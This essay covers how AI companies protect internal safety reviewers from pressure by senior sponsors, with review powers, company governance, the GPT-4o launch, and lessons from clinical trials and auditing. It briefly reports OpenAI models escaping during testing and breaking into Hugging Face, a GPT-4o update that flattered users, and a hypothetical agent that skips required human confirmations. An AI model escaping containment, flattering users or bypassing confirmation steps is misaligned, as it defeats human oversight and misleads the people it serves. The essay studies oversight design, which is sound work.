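# Protecting internal AI safety reviewers from pressure by senior project sponsors

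## What internal safety reviewers do and how sponsors put pressure on them

AI companies ask some of their own employees to judge whether a new system is safe enough to release. At OpenAI, a panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group assesses each major launch under the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). This is a safety framework, a company's published rules on which tests and safeguards a powerful model needs. At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, a launch review forum approves model releases (Google, 2026).

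A reviewer is an employee whose job includes judging whether a project is safe enough to proceed. The review body is the group of reviewers that gives the formal judgment. The sponsor is the senior person who wants the project to go ahead and is accountable for its success, often an executive in charge of products or research. The sponsor and reviewers work for the same employer, but the sponsor usually outranks the reviewers and has more say over budgets and schedules. A reviewer who finds a problem may therefore have to report it to people who can make the reviewer's working life worse.

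In a hypothetical case, a laboratory plans to release an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for a user with little supervision, on day 30 of its schedule. The chief product officer is the project's sponsor, and there are four safety reviewers. The agent must ask a person to confirm certain actions before taking them, and the laboratory has agreed to release it only if it skips a required confirmation in fewer than 1% of trials. On day 18, twelve days before the planned release, test results show that the agent skipped the confirmation in 6 of 200 trials, or 3%.

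### From proposal to launch

Before any testing, someone has to decide whether a project needs review. OpenAI's rules cover every frontier model the company plans to release, some agents that only its own staff will use, and significant changes to how people can use an existing model. The advisory group decides doubtful cases.

The reviewers then help choose the tests. For each danger, they work out how the harm could happen, what measurement would reveal it and what result would be too high. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and decides beforehand which scores would be worrying. If the results leave doubt, the advisory group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to misuse the model.

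Reviewers have to interpret test results. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. It also treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what the model can do. According to its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, OpenAI has treated models as over a danger threshold when it could not rule that out. On day 18 of the invented case, the four reviewers similarly need to know whether the six skips reflect the agent's real behaviour or a fault in the test, and what the agent did after each one.

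The reviewers then make a recommendation. At OpenAI, staff compile a Capabilities Report on what the model can do. If the model is dangerous enough to need special protection, they add a Safeguards Report, which describes each way harm could happen, the protection against it, the evidence that the protection works, and the risk that remains. The advisory group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. For the invented agent, the reviewers might propose fixing the problem and repeating the test, or releasing the agent with its riskiest actions switched off.

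Signing off is a separate act from recommending, and different people may do it. At OpenAI the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. Four terms describe what can happen around that decision:

- A hold is a temporary stop that lasts until the project meets a stated condition or a higher authority lifts it.
- A veto is a refusal that nobody in management can reverse.
- An override is a decision by someone with higher authority to proceed against the reviewers' judgment.
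- Escalation means passing a warning to someone with more power to act.

In the invented case, the reviewers might place a hold until the agent passes a second test. The chief executive might override the hold, and the reviewers might then escalate to the board. The laboratory's rules determine who may take each of these steps.

Reviewers continue working after release. OpenAI records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that reasoning. For the invented agent, one such condition might be a new feature that gives it access to users' bank accounts. Warnings can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press, and OpenAI's response teams look for the cause. The sponsor often has more at stake by then, because withdrawing a product tends to cost more than postponing it.

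### The three lines model

Banks and many other companies divide these duties according to the "three lines" model. According to Schuett (2022), *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, the model's origins are obscure and the first explicit mentions date from 2003. It spread after the financial crisis of 2007–08, when supervisors began to recommend it. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes the best-known version. Its "lines" are roles that people perform at the same time, not stages that a project passes through.

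| Line | Task | At an AI company, on Schuett's proposal | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Own the risk: build the product and manage its dangers | Research leads and product managers, up to the executives above them | The chief product officer and the agent team |
| Second | Support and challenge the people who own the risk | Risk management, legal and compliance staff | The four reviewers |
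| Third | Check whether the controls work, and tell the board | Internal audit | An auditor who asks whether the reviewers saw all the results |

Under this scheme, the chief product officer is responsible for the agent's risks as well as its launch, and cannot leave safety entirely to the reviewers. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code for advanced AI models accept a similar division of responsibility. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code makes executives who run activities such as research or product development responsible for managing a model's risks. Another executive, who must not also run those activities, supports and monitors the risk work. Small companies have a lighter version of these requirements.

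Staff who challenge a project from inside management are in a weak position. The IIA concedes that, because they take part in management's decisions, they are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting line (the chain of managers who set a person's work, pay and promotion). Schuett collected further criticisms from the banking literature. Risk staff work close to people who seek profit and may pick up their attitude to risk. Some lack the expertise to challenge what they see, and they may not realise that the product team is showing them only what it chooses to. The last criticism applies directly to four reviewers who rely on the sponsor's engineers for their test records.

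Internal audit has stronger protection. Under the IIA's principles, the board hires and fires the head of the unit, and the auditors have free access to people and data. They also stay out of management's decisions, since they could not credibly check a launch they had helped to approve. Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that people often use "internal audit" for any check by a company's own staff. The four reviewers who test the agent are not internal auditors in the strict sense. Schuett also warns that senior management can capture even a formally independent audit unit. Outside checks can supplement internal audit. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose the company's board, request external review of the company's risk reports.

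The three lines model is widely used, but there is little evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75% of those who knew the model said that their organisation followed it. Schuett looked for good studies of whether it reduces risk and found none. The nearest evidence concerns internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. That survey was small, measured only perceptions, and did not examine whether reviewers inside management can withstand pressure from a sponsor. Schuett also found no sign in 2022 that the large technology companies or AI laboratories had adopted the model, and he noted that their safety and ethics teams rarely saw risk management as their responsibility. The model is useful here mainly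 for working out who owns a risk, who questions the owner and who checks both.

### How pressure reaches the reviewers

Pressure on a review is improper when it changes the reviewers' conclusion, or the evidence they see, for reasons unrelated to the risk. It can also leave their conclusion alone and deprive it of effect. There are seven main routes, and each could appear in the invented case:

- Threats to job or pay: the chief product officer tells a reviewer on day 19 that this year's promotions will go to people who help products ship.
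- Narrowed scope: the sponsor asks the reviewers to judge only the agent's new features, which leaves out the confirmation step.
- Withheld information: the product team sends a summary of the 200 trials but keeps back the records of what the agent did after each skip.
- A shortened timetable: the sponsor moves the launch from day 30 to day 22, too soon for a fix and a second test.
- Going round the body: the sponsor renames the launch a "limited preview" and gets the chief executive's approval without telling the reviewers.
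- Reorganising the body: on day 20 the company moves two of the four reviewers to another project and replaces them with members of the agent team.
- Self-censorship: a junior reviewer who thinks the agent unsafe writes "minor concerns" because she expects the sponsor to be annoyed.

These routes call for different defences. Job security helps a reviewer who fears dismissal, but even a fearless reviewer can approve a dangerous agent if they see only part of the test records. If the sponsor bypasses the review body, the reviewers may reach the right conclusion without affecting the decision.

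Self-censorship is the hardest route to detect because it can happen without the sponsor doing anything. It grows with the authority gradient, the difference in rank or standing that makes a junior person slow to challenge a senior one. The other routes do not always involve bad intent either. A sponsor may bring a date forward because they are optimistic about the fix, but the reviewers lose as many days as they would if the sponsor meant to rush them.

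Threats can also be subtle. The European code's examples of retaliation include negative evaluations and hostile work environments as well as dismissal and demotion. These examples concern people who give information to the authorities, but a manager can do the same to a reviewer who objects in a meeting. The code also lists computing power among the resources that risk staff need, along with people, money and information. Without computing time, the four reviewers could not repeat their 200 trials, no matter how long they were given.

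Outside assessors face some of the same difficulties. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information. Internal reviewers are probably more exposed to pressure, because the company also pays their salaries and can change their jobs.

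David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw the safety reports for 12 of its model launches. After resigning in 2026, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take the care he thinks necessary, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson was well placed to see how much time the reports got, but his complaint, as Reuters relayed it, is about the pace of the whole company and does not show that a sponsor cut a particular review short.

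### Telling pressure from argument

Sponsors are entitled to argue with reviewers, and this often improves the review because the product team usually knows the system best. The chief product officer might point out that the 200 trials used an old version of the agent, or that a fault in the test software kept the confirmation request from appearing on the screen in some of them. If either is true, the reviewers' figure is wrong and they should want to know.

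Delay can also do harm. If the laboratory's customers already use an older agent that skips confirmations more often than the new one, every extra week of review keeps the worse product in use. Even without that danger, a delay from which reviewers learn nothing costs money and keeps a useful product from people who want it. Schuett lists added friction among the drawbacks of internal audit, and OpenAI asks its advisory group to make recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. A sponsor can fairly ask what another week of testing would reveal.

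Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies structured opportunities to correct outside auditors' factual errors while preventing undue influence on the conclusions. This rule also suits internal reviewers. In practice, the distinction depends on whether the reviewers can check what the sponsor tells them and reject it without being penalized. The claim about the old version counts as a factual correction, since the reviewers can look up which version they tested. A remark about promotions is undue influence because it has nothing to do with the agent and the reviewer is penalized for ignoring it.

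Commercial arguments are harder to sort. "Our competitors will launch first" may be a plea to hurry, or it may be a real claim about risk, that holding back one agent protects nobody if equally dangerous ones are already on sale. OpenAI has written conditions for acting on this kind of argument. It may adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. A sponsor who wants to use the argument therefore needs evidence for it.

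A sponsor's rank adds pressure, because reviewers hear "Are you sure?" differently from the chief product officer than from a colleague. Sending the sponsor's case in writing to all four reviewers at once reduces the influence of rank and leaves a record that others can check.

An override is not always improper pressure. The chief executive may accept that the agent exceeds its limit, decide that the benefits justify the risk and take responsibility for the launch. That may be a bad decision, but the finding of 6 skips in 200 trials stays on file for the board to read. If the sponsor instead persuades frightened reviewers to report a pass, neither the chief executive nor the board will know that the agent failed.

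## Deciding what the reviewers can stop and who can overrule them

Before a dispute arises, a company has to decide how much its reviewers can stop. It can let them only advise, require the sponsor to answer their advice in writing, let them place a hold that only a named higher authority can lift, or give them a veto. The table applies each power to the invented agent, which failed its confirmation test.

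| Power | What the chief product officer must do to launch | Likely delay | Who answers for the launch | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Hear the advice | Almost none | Nobody in particular | The officer ignores it and leaves no trace |
| Advice with a written answer | Reply to each finding and sign the reply | A day or two | The officer who signs | Replies turn into stock phrases |
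| Hold | Meet the stated condition, or persuade the named authority to lift the hold | Days or weeks | Whoever lifts the hold | The authority lifts every hold, or reviewers are afraid to place one |
| Veto | Change the agent until the reviewers accept it, or go to the board | No fixed limit | The reviewers | Reviewers save it for disasters, and management fights over who sits on the body |

Limiting reviewers to giving advice takes little effort, and sponsors may share information more freely with people who cannot block them. It works if the person deciding takes the advice seriously. But the chief product officer could read the reviewers' finding and launch the agent an hour later. If the agent later emptied a customer's account, investigators would find the warning but might never learn who had decided to disregard it.

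A written answer records who made the decision and why. The officer would have to explain why a 3% failure rate is acceptable when the agreed limit is 1%. The answer has to address the particular finding, because "risk noted and accepted" would fit any project. Some sponsors will reconsider when they see the explanation on paper. The weakness is that the person with the most to gain from the launch still makes the decision.

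A hold keeps the agent off the market while people argue, so the sponsor has a reason to pay for the fix. Under the two weaker powers, the launch goes ahead unless someone stops it, so a long argument benefits the sponsor. The reviewers must state an exact condition for lifting the hold, since people can argue over what "improve reliability" requires. They might require 300 new trials without a skipped confirmation. An agent that skipped 1% of confirmations would pass that test only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), compared with about 13% for a test of 200 trials.

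Whoever can lift the hold must outrank the sponsor and should have less at stake in the launch date. A chief executive who has promised investors a launch on day 30 is a poor choice, and a board committee would be better.

A veto gives reviewers a decision they may be badly placed to make, because they know how often the agent fails but not necessarily how much good it would do or the effects of a month's delay. A veto can also increase the pressure on them, because a sponsor can appeal a hold to the chief executive but can fight a veto only by pressuring the four reviewers or whoever appoints them. A veto therefore suits a short list of dangers that the company has decided in advance no benefit could justify, and it is safer when held by people who do not work for management. For most launches, a hold with a strict override rule is better.

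### OpenAI

OpenAI gives its internal review body, the Safety Advisory Group, the weakest of these powers. The chief executive or a delegate decides, including how much remaining risk to accept. OpenAI says its leaders can act without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster" a launch by delaying its review. Leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed.

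Some record-keeping rules make the group's advice harder to ignore. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for going ahead with major launches. The framework does not explicitly require OpenAI to answer each of the group's objections.

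The board is above the chief executive and can reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports.

The committee gained stronger powers in October 2025, when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit foundation that still appoints the corporation's directors, and it can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release. The company's management cannot reverse these decisions, so on paper the committee has a veto. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring in return for 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the change. When directors decide safety and security questions, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders'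 financial interests. OpenAI has not published the contract language that would show which decisions count as "safety and security".

The committee has used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain reports that he described "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, the committee's questions or requests for more data before a final review also delayed a model. Kolter said the committee had met no pushback.

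This is better evidence than a written policy because it concerns what people did. However, it comes from the committee's own chair, and the public does not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what prompted them. If management never resisted, the testimony does not show what would happen if it did. The informal delays may matter as much as the formal ones, since a committee that can refuse to finish its review until it sees the data already has some power to delay a model.

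Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do this reliably. Its members are part-time directors, who have to rely on what management sends them if they have no staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although the nonprofit has hired people to give away money. In September 2026 the nonprofit also had no chief executive.

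The campaigners also object to the overlap between the two boards. Every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sits on the company's board, so nearly all the people who can stop a launch share responsibility for the business that wants it. The agreements gave OpenAI a year from the restructuring to appoint a second director who serves only the nonprofit, but after ten months it had not named one. It had added two directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is an OpenAI customer. Directors who sit on both boards know the business well and must take annual training on their separate duties, but training does not remove the conflict. Kolter's testimony does not reveal how the others voted.

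### Whether OpenAI has replaced its framework

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a rewrite of the April 2025 framework, but it seems not to have published one by late November. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. One reason was that OpenAI models escaped during testing and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. The other was evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattack skills.

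Later documents still relied on the old thresholds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rated the model Critical under the existing framework. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its safety practices for training. No headline on OpenAI's *Safety* news page between 7 October and 9 November announced a new version. The November safety report on GPT-6.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, again used the "High" and "Critical" levels.

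The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 did not replace OpenAI's older framework either. When publishing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document refers readers to the older one for details of who approves a launch. As Not For Private Gain points out, breaking the newer framework exposes OpenAI to penalties under Californian law, but the newer framework does not itself give the Safety Advisory Group the job of deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold or has sufficient safeguards.

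Astra also exposed a gap in the rules. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it first. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising Astra's safeguards instead of following standards it had already written.

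OpenAI's leaders could decide both whether Astra met the conditions and whether to change those conditions. The advisory group reviews proposed changes to the framework, but again it can only make a recommendation. A company can therefore overrule its reviewers by rewriting the rule behind a finding, without rejecting the finding itself. Any rule change made while a project is under review should require the same signature and notice to the board as an override.

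In September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted a way to determine how the company had reached it. A halt that begins with the reviewers is better evidence of their power than one the chief executive orders for other reasons. The advisory group also depends on staff to prepare its evidence, and *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the company disbanded one such team in July.

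### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff wrote a report on what a model could do and which safeguards it had. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of making the policy work, then decided whether to proceed. If they decided to proceed, they first had to send the decision and the reports behind it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

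Since the officer and the chief executive shared the decision, the officer could in principle block a launch that the chief executive wanted, which OpenAI's advisory group cannot do. How useful that power is depends on who holds the post. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder can stand up to a chief executive more easily than a junior employee can, but a head of science may also be sponsoring the model under review.

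The board had to approve changes to the policy, after consulting the trust. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote it and dropped the commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. This weakened anyone inside the company who might want to stop a model, because they can no longer point to a promise that obliges the company to stop. The trust's influence is mostly indirect. It has a say in choosing directors and can request outside review, but neither power lets it stop a particular launch.

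Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 required staff to draw up a response plan for models that came close to a dangerous level of ability. The plan needed approval from at least one of the laboratory's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The September 2025 version allowed a release only after the appropriate governance body had judged the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

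A body whose approval is necessary can stop a launch by withholding it, but neither version specified who could overrule a council that refused. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a refusal would be final or whether a more senior executive at Google could reverse it. The councils also drew their leaders from senior management. In 2025, a co-founder led the AGI Safety Council, and the chief operating officer co-led the Responsibility and Safety Council.

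### Launches that went round the reviewers or over them

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on some Bing users in India. The two companies had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve such releases. In June 2024 Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that the board had not approved this one, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but acknowledged after the article was published that they had.

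*The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, reports that OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. It also reports that Altman told the board the joint body had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. When the director Helen Toner asked for the documents, she found approval for only one.

The strength of the joint board's powers made little difference in these episodes because nobody had brought the decision to it, so a veto would have been as useless as advice. A technical lock might have helped, because the engineers who control access to a model can refuse to release it to the public until they have the approval document.

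The GPT-4 Turbo case concerns who may decide that a launch needs no review. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, in 2023 that OpenAI's legal department had said the model did not have to go before the joint board. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who replied that he had not said so. This may have been an honest misunderstanding, and the account does not establish whether the rules required a review. But the question should never have depended on one executive's report of what another had said. A signed note from the lawyer would have resolved it quickly. OpenAI's current framework is better because it refers cases where coverage is unclear to the Safety Advisory Group.

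On 25 April 2025, OpenAI's decision-makers launched an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, despite hearing from some expert testers that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but OpenAI had not tested specifically for flattery. The company then found that the model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and began withdrawing the update three days after launch. The following month it called the launch the wrong decision and promised to block future launches on the basis of testers' impressions, even without a measurement to support them.

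The testers could only advise. Requiring decision-makers to answer them in writing might have exposed the flaw in the argument for launching. The main evidence for the update was that users liked it, but users would probably also like a model that flattered them. A hold would have allowed time to build the missing test for flattery.

OpenAI's formal review body probably had no say. Ten days before the launch, OpenAI had published its current framework, which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI left persuasion risks to other policies, reasoning that they did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. A company can give its reviewers a lot of power over a few catastrophic dangers but almost none over the problems its customers are most likely to encounter.

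### What clinical trials do

Medicine has a well-developed system for giving companies advice they cannot quietly ignore. Many large trials have a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians from outside the company running the trial. They review the results during the trial and recommend whether to continue, change or stop it. The company, or a steering committee acting for it, then decides.

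A charter, normally agreed before the committee sees any results, fixes its membership, meetings and conflict-of-interest rules. It also sets statistical limits, so nobody has to argue about the threshold after a result arrives. The US Food and Drug Administration described the usual format of the meetings in 2006 guidance. In an open session, the company's staff can discuss matters such as recruitment and data quality. They leave before the closed session, where the committee compares treated and untreated patients with help from a statistician who is preferably independent of the company. The company does not see these comparisons while the trial continues, so it cannot alter the trial in response to them or press members over a result it dislikes.

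The committee sends its recommendation in writing. The company can reject it, but the charter can require the company to give written reasons and to inform the regulator and the ethics boards that protect the patients. The regulator and the boards can then act against the company.

A dispute in March 2021 shows the value of a second recipient. AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in an American trial. The trial's monitoring committee was concerned that the figure relied on outdated information, and wrote to both the company and the US government institute that had helped set up the trial. The institute made the concern public within a day, and AstraZeneca published a revised figure of 76% that week. The correction was small and concerned an announcement, not a decision to stop a trial. It was fast because the committee had also written to someone outside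 the company.

An AI company could easily copy the charter, the closed session and the written recommendation. In the invented case, the chief product officer would explain the agent to the four reviewers, answer their questions and leave before they discussed the 6 failures. Two other protections are harder to reproduce. Members of a monitoring committee have jobs elsewhere, while the reviewers depend on the company for their salaries. And a drug company that dismisses its committee's safety warning may fail to get its drug approved, whereas an AI company seldom needs anyone's permission to launch.

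A monitoring committee sees results that the company cannot, but AI reviewers often see only what the product team sends them. A closed session is therefore of little use unless the reviewers also have direct access to the test records.

### A short override rule

A company that gives its reviewers a hold needs a rule for lifting it against their judgment. The following draft fits on half a page:

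1. Only the chief executive may override a hold. If the chief executive is the project's sponsor, only the board's safety committee may do so.
2. The person who overrides the hold signs a statement. It sets out the reviewers' finding in their own words, the reasons for going ahead, the harm to be expected and the safeguards in place. The reviewers may attach a reply, which nobody else may edit.
3. Every member of the board's safety committee receives the statement, the reply and the full review at least 48 hours before launch.
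4. The override covers one version of one product. It expires on a stated date, no more than 14 days after launch, or as soon as the product fails a new test. The hold then returns and the company withdraws the product. Only the board's safety committee may renew an override.

Requiring a named person prevents a repeat of the confusion over GPT-4 Turbo, when one executive relied on what another had supposedly said. Notifying the board spares directors from learning of a launch through a hallway conversation. The expiry date forces someone to review the decision after the launch, when attention has moved to the next product. The 48-hour and 14-day periods are judgment calls, and a company with slower product cycles might choose longer ones.

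Suppose the four reviewers place a hold on the agent on day 18 and ask for 300 new trials without a skip. The engineers finish a fix on day 25, but the trials will not end until day 33, three days after the planned launch. On day 26 the chief product officer asks the chief executive for an override, because a large customer expects the agent on day 30.

The chief executive now has to write down the expected harm. If 2,000 customers each use the agent for five actions a day that need confirmation, the agent would carry out 300 of those 10,000 daily actions without asking at the measured rate of 3%. At the agreed limit of 1%, it would carry out 100. The fix may have lowered the rate, but nobody has yet measured by how much. After writing this down, the chief executive may well prefer to call the customer and ask for three more days.

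If the chief executive still wants to launch, the statement might require that payments, the agent's riskiest actions, be switched off and that the override expire on day 37. The board's safety committee must have the papers by day 28. One reviewer attaches a reply noting that the agent can also delete files. If the agent completes its 300 trials on day 33 without skipping a confirmation, it has met the condition and the hold ends. If it skips one, the override lapses that day and the company withdraws the agent, whatever the customer expects.

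An executive could still get round the rule, most easily by pressing the reviewers to lift the hold themselves so that no override is needed. The reviewers should therefore be able to lift a hold only by recording the evidence that the agent has met the condition. The rule also needs an exception for emergencies. If the new version repairs a fault that is already hurting customers, 48 hours' notice could do more harm than good, so the papers should go to the board at launch instead.

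Expiry gives no protection when a company cannot reverse a release. For example, once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, the company cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded. The board's safety committee should decide on such releases itself, before launch.

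## Choosing and paying the reviewers

A sponsor who cannot lift a hold may still prevent one by choosing lenient reviewers or influencing their pay. Financial auditing has the same weakness. A company usually hires and pays the firm that checks its accounts, although investors and lenders are the ones who rely on the result. Psychologists and economists have studied how this arrangement affects auditors, and one group tested a remedy on pollution auditors in India.

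### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to get a yearly environmental audit. In the part of the scheme that the researchers studied, each factory hires a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Under the existing rules, an audit firm could lose its licence for an inaccurate report and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Factories paid about 24,000 for an audit, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

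Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and picked about half at random for a new scheme, which ran for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
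- A central pool paid the auditors, so the plants did not. In the first year each audit earned a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plant, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat readings more closely earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

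The remaining plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these plants, so the researchers could compare both groups' reports with independent measurements. Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in chimney gases, they reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, but only 41% were according to the repeat readings. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention.

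The new scheme cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the new scheme, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The auditors' particle readings still bunched below the limit more than the repeat readings did, which shows that some false reporting continued.

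The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the scheme was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, mainly for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimate, which drops to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings.

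Because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the repeat readings together, nobody knows how much each would have achieved alone. Only the accuracy bonus started later. Reported pollution at plants in the scheme jumped when it began, which suggests that it helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing figures if nobody repeated the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still attract customers if auditors were not randomly assigned. A company that copies only the cheapest part may therefore not get the same result.

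The comparison with AI holds for some of a reviewer's work. An engineer can rerun the invented agent's 200 trials and see whether it again skips about 3% of its confirmations, much as a college can take a second sample of waste water. But no repeat test can settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The factories also cleaned up because a regulator could punish them, and few AI sponsors face a comparable threat.

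### Bias without dishonesty

A safety reviewer who is too generous to a project often believes what she writes, unlike an auditor in Gujarat who invented a reading and knew it was false. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) describe how pressures build up gradually and professionals slant their conclusions without noticing, a process they call "moral seduction".

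This is partly because people with a stake in a conclusion notice the evidence for it and look harder for faults in the evidence against it. They are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, and an auditor's job is largely to approve accounts that the client has prepared. A safety reviewer who receives a finished report from the sponsor's team is in much the same position.

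Small concessions lead to larger ones through escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing project because of what has already gone into it. In an example from Moore and colleagues, an auditor lets a client use an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow. The next year the client goes slightly over the edge, and the auditor stays quiet because objecting would cast doubt on the first decision. In the third year the auditor approves a clear breach, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, they are hiding it together. At every stage, objecting would bring certain and immediate trouble while silence only risks disgrace later, and people tend to gamble when the alternative is a sure loss.

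The 2006 article assembled this theory from earlier research, and *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested parts of it. The researchers gave 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms five invented accounting problems, none with a clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company in the problem had hired them, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%, even though nobody's pay depended on the answer.

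The difference is modest and comes from hypothetical cases. The auditors' own valuations also leaned towards the company that had supposedly hired them, but by too little to rule out chance. However, these auditors had reason to be careful, because they had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after an auditing scandal, and the consent form they signed had the word "bias" in its title.

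The experiment also varied whether auditors worked out the right accounting before or after they judged the company's version. The order made no detectable difference to how readily they went along with the company. An AI company should therefore not rely on reviewers forming their own view before they read the sponsor's.

A second experiment separated the effect of money from the effect of working for someone. The researchers put 112 members of the public into groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of an invented company and an adviser for each side. After advising, the advisers privately estimated the company's value and earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of the $14 million that a panel of experts had estimated. The sellers' advisers averaged $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The gap appeared even among advisers on a flat fee, who gained nothing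 by favouring their client.

The advisers knew that their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. Those working for buyers thought it had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million on average, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. Moore and colleagues found no significant difference between advisers on a flat fee, those whose pay depended on the outcome and those who hoped for more work from the client. But Moore and colleagues studied only 56 advisers, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay.

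These advisers had argued for one side before anyone asked them to be neutral. A safety reviewer is in a similar position if she spends a month helping the product team design its safeguards and then has to judge whether they are good enough. A flat salary would not make her neutral. It would be better to have one reviewer help with the design and another judge the result.

Disclosing the conflict, a popular remedy, does little to remove the bias. Research that Moore and colleagues cite found that advisers may become more willing to give biased advice once the recipient knows about their interest. The recipient also cannot tell how much to discount the advice. If a reviewer declares that she owns company shares and then reports "minor concerns", the chief executive cannot know whether a reviewer without shares would have called them serious.

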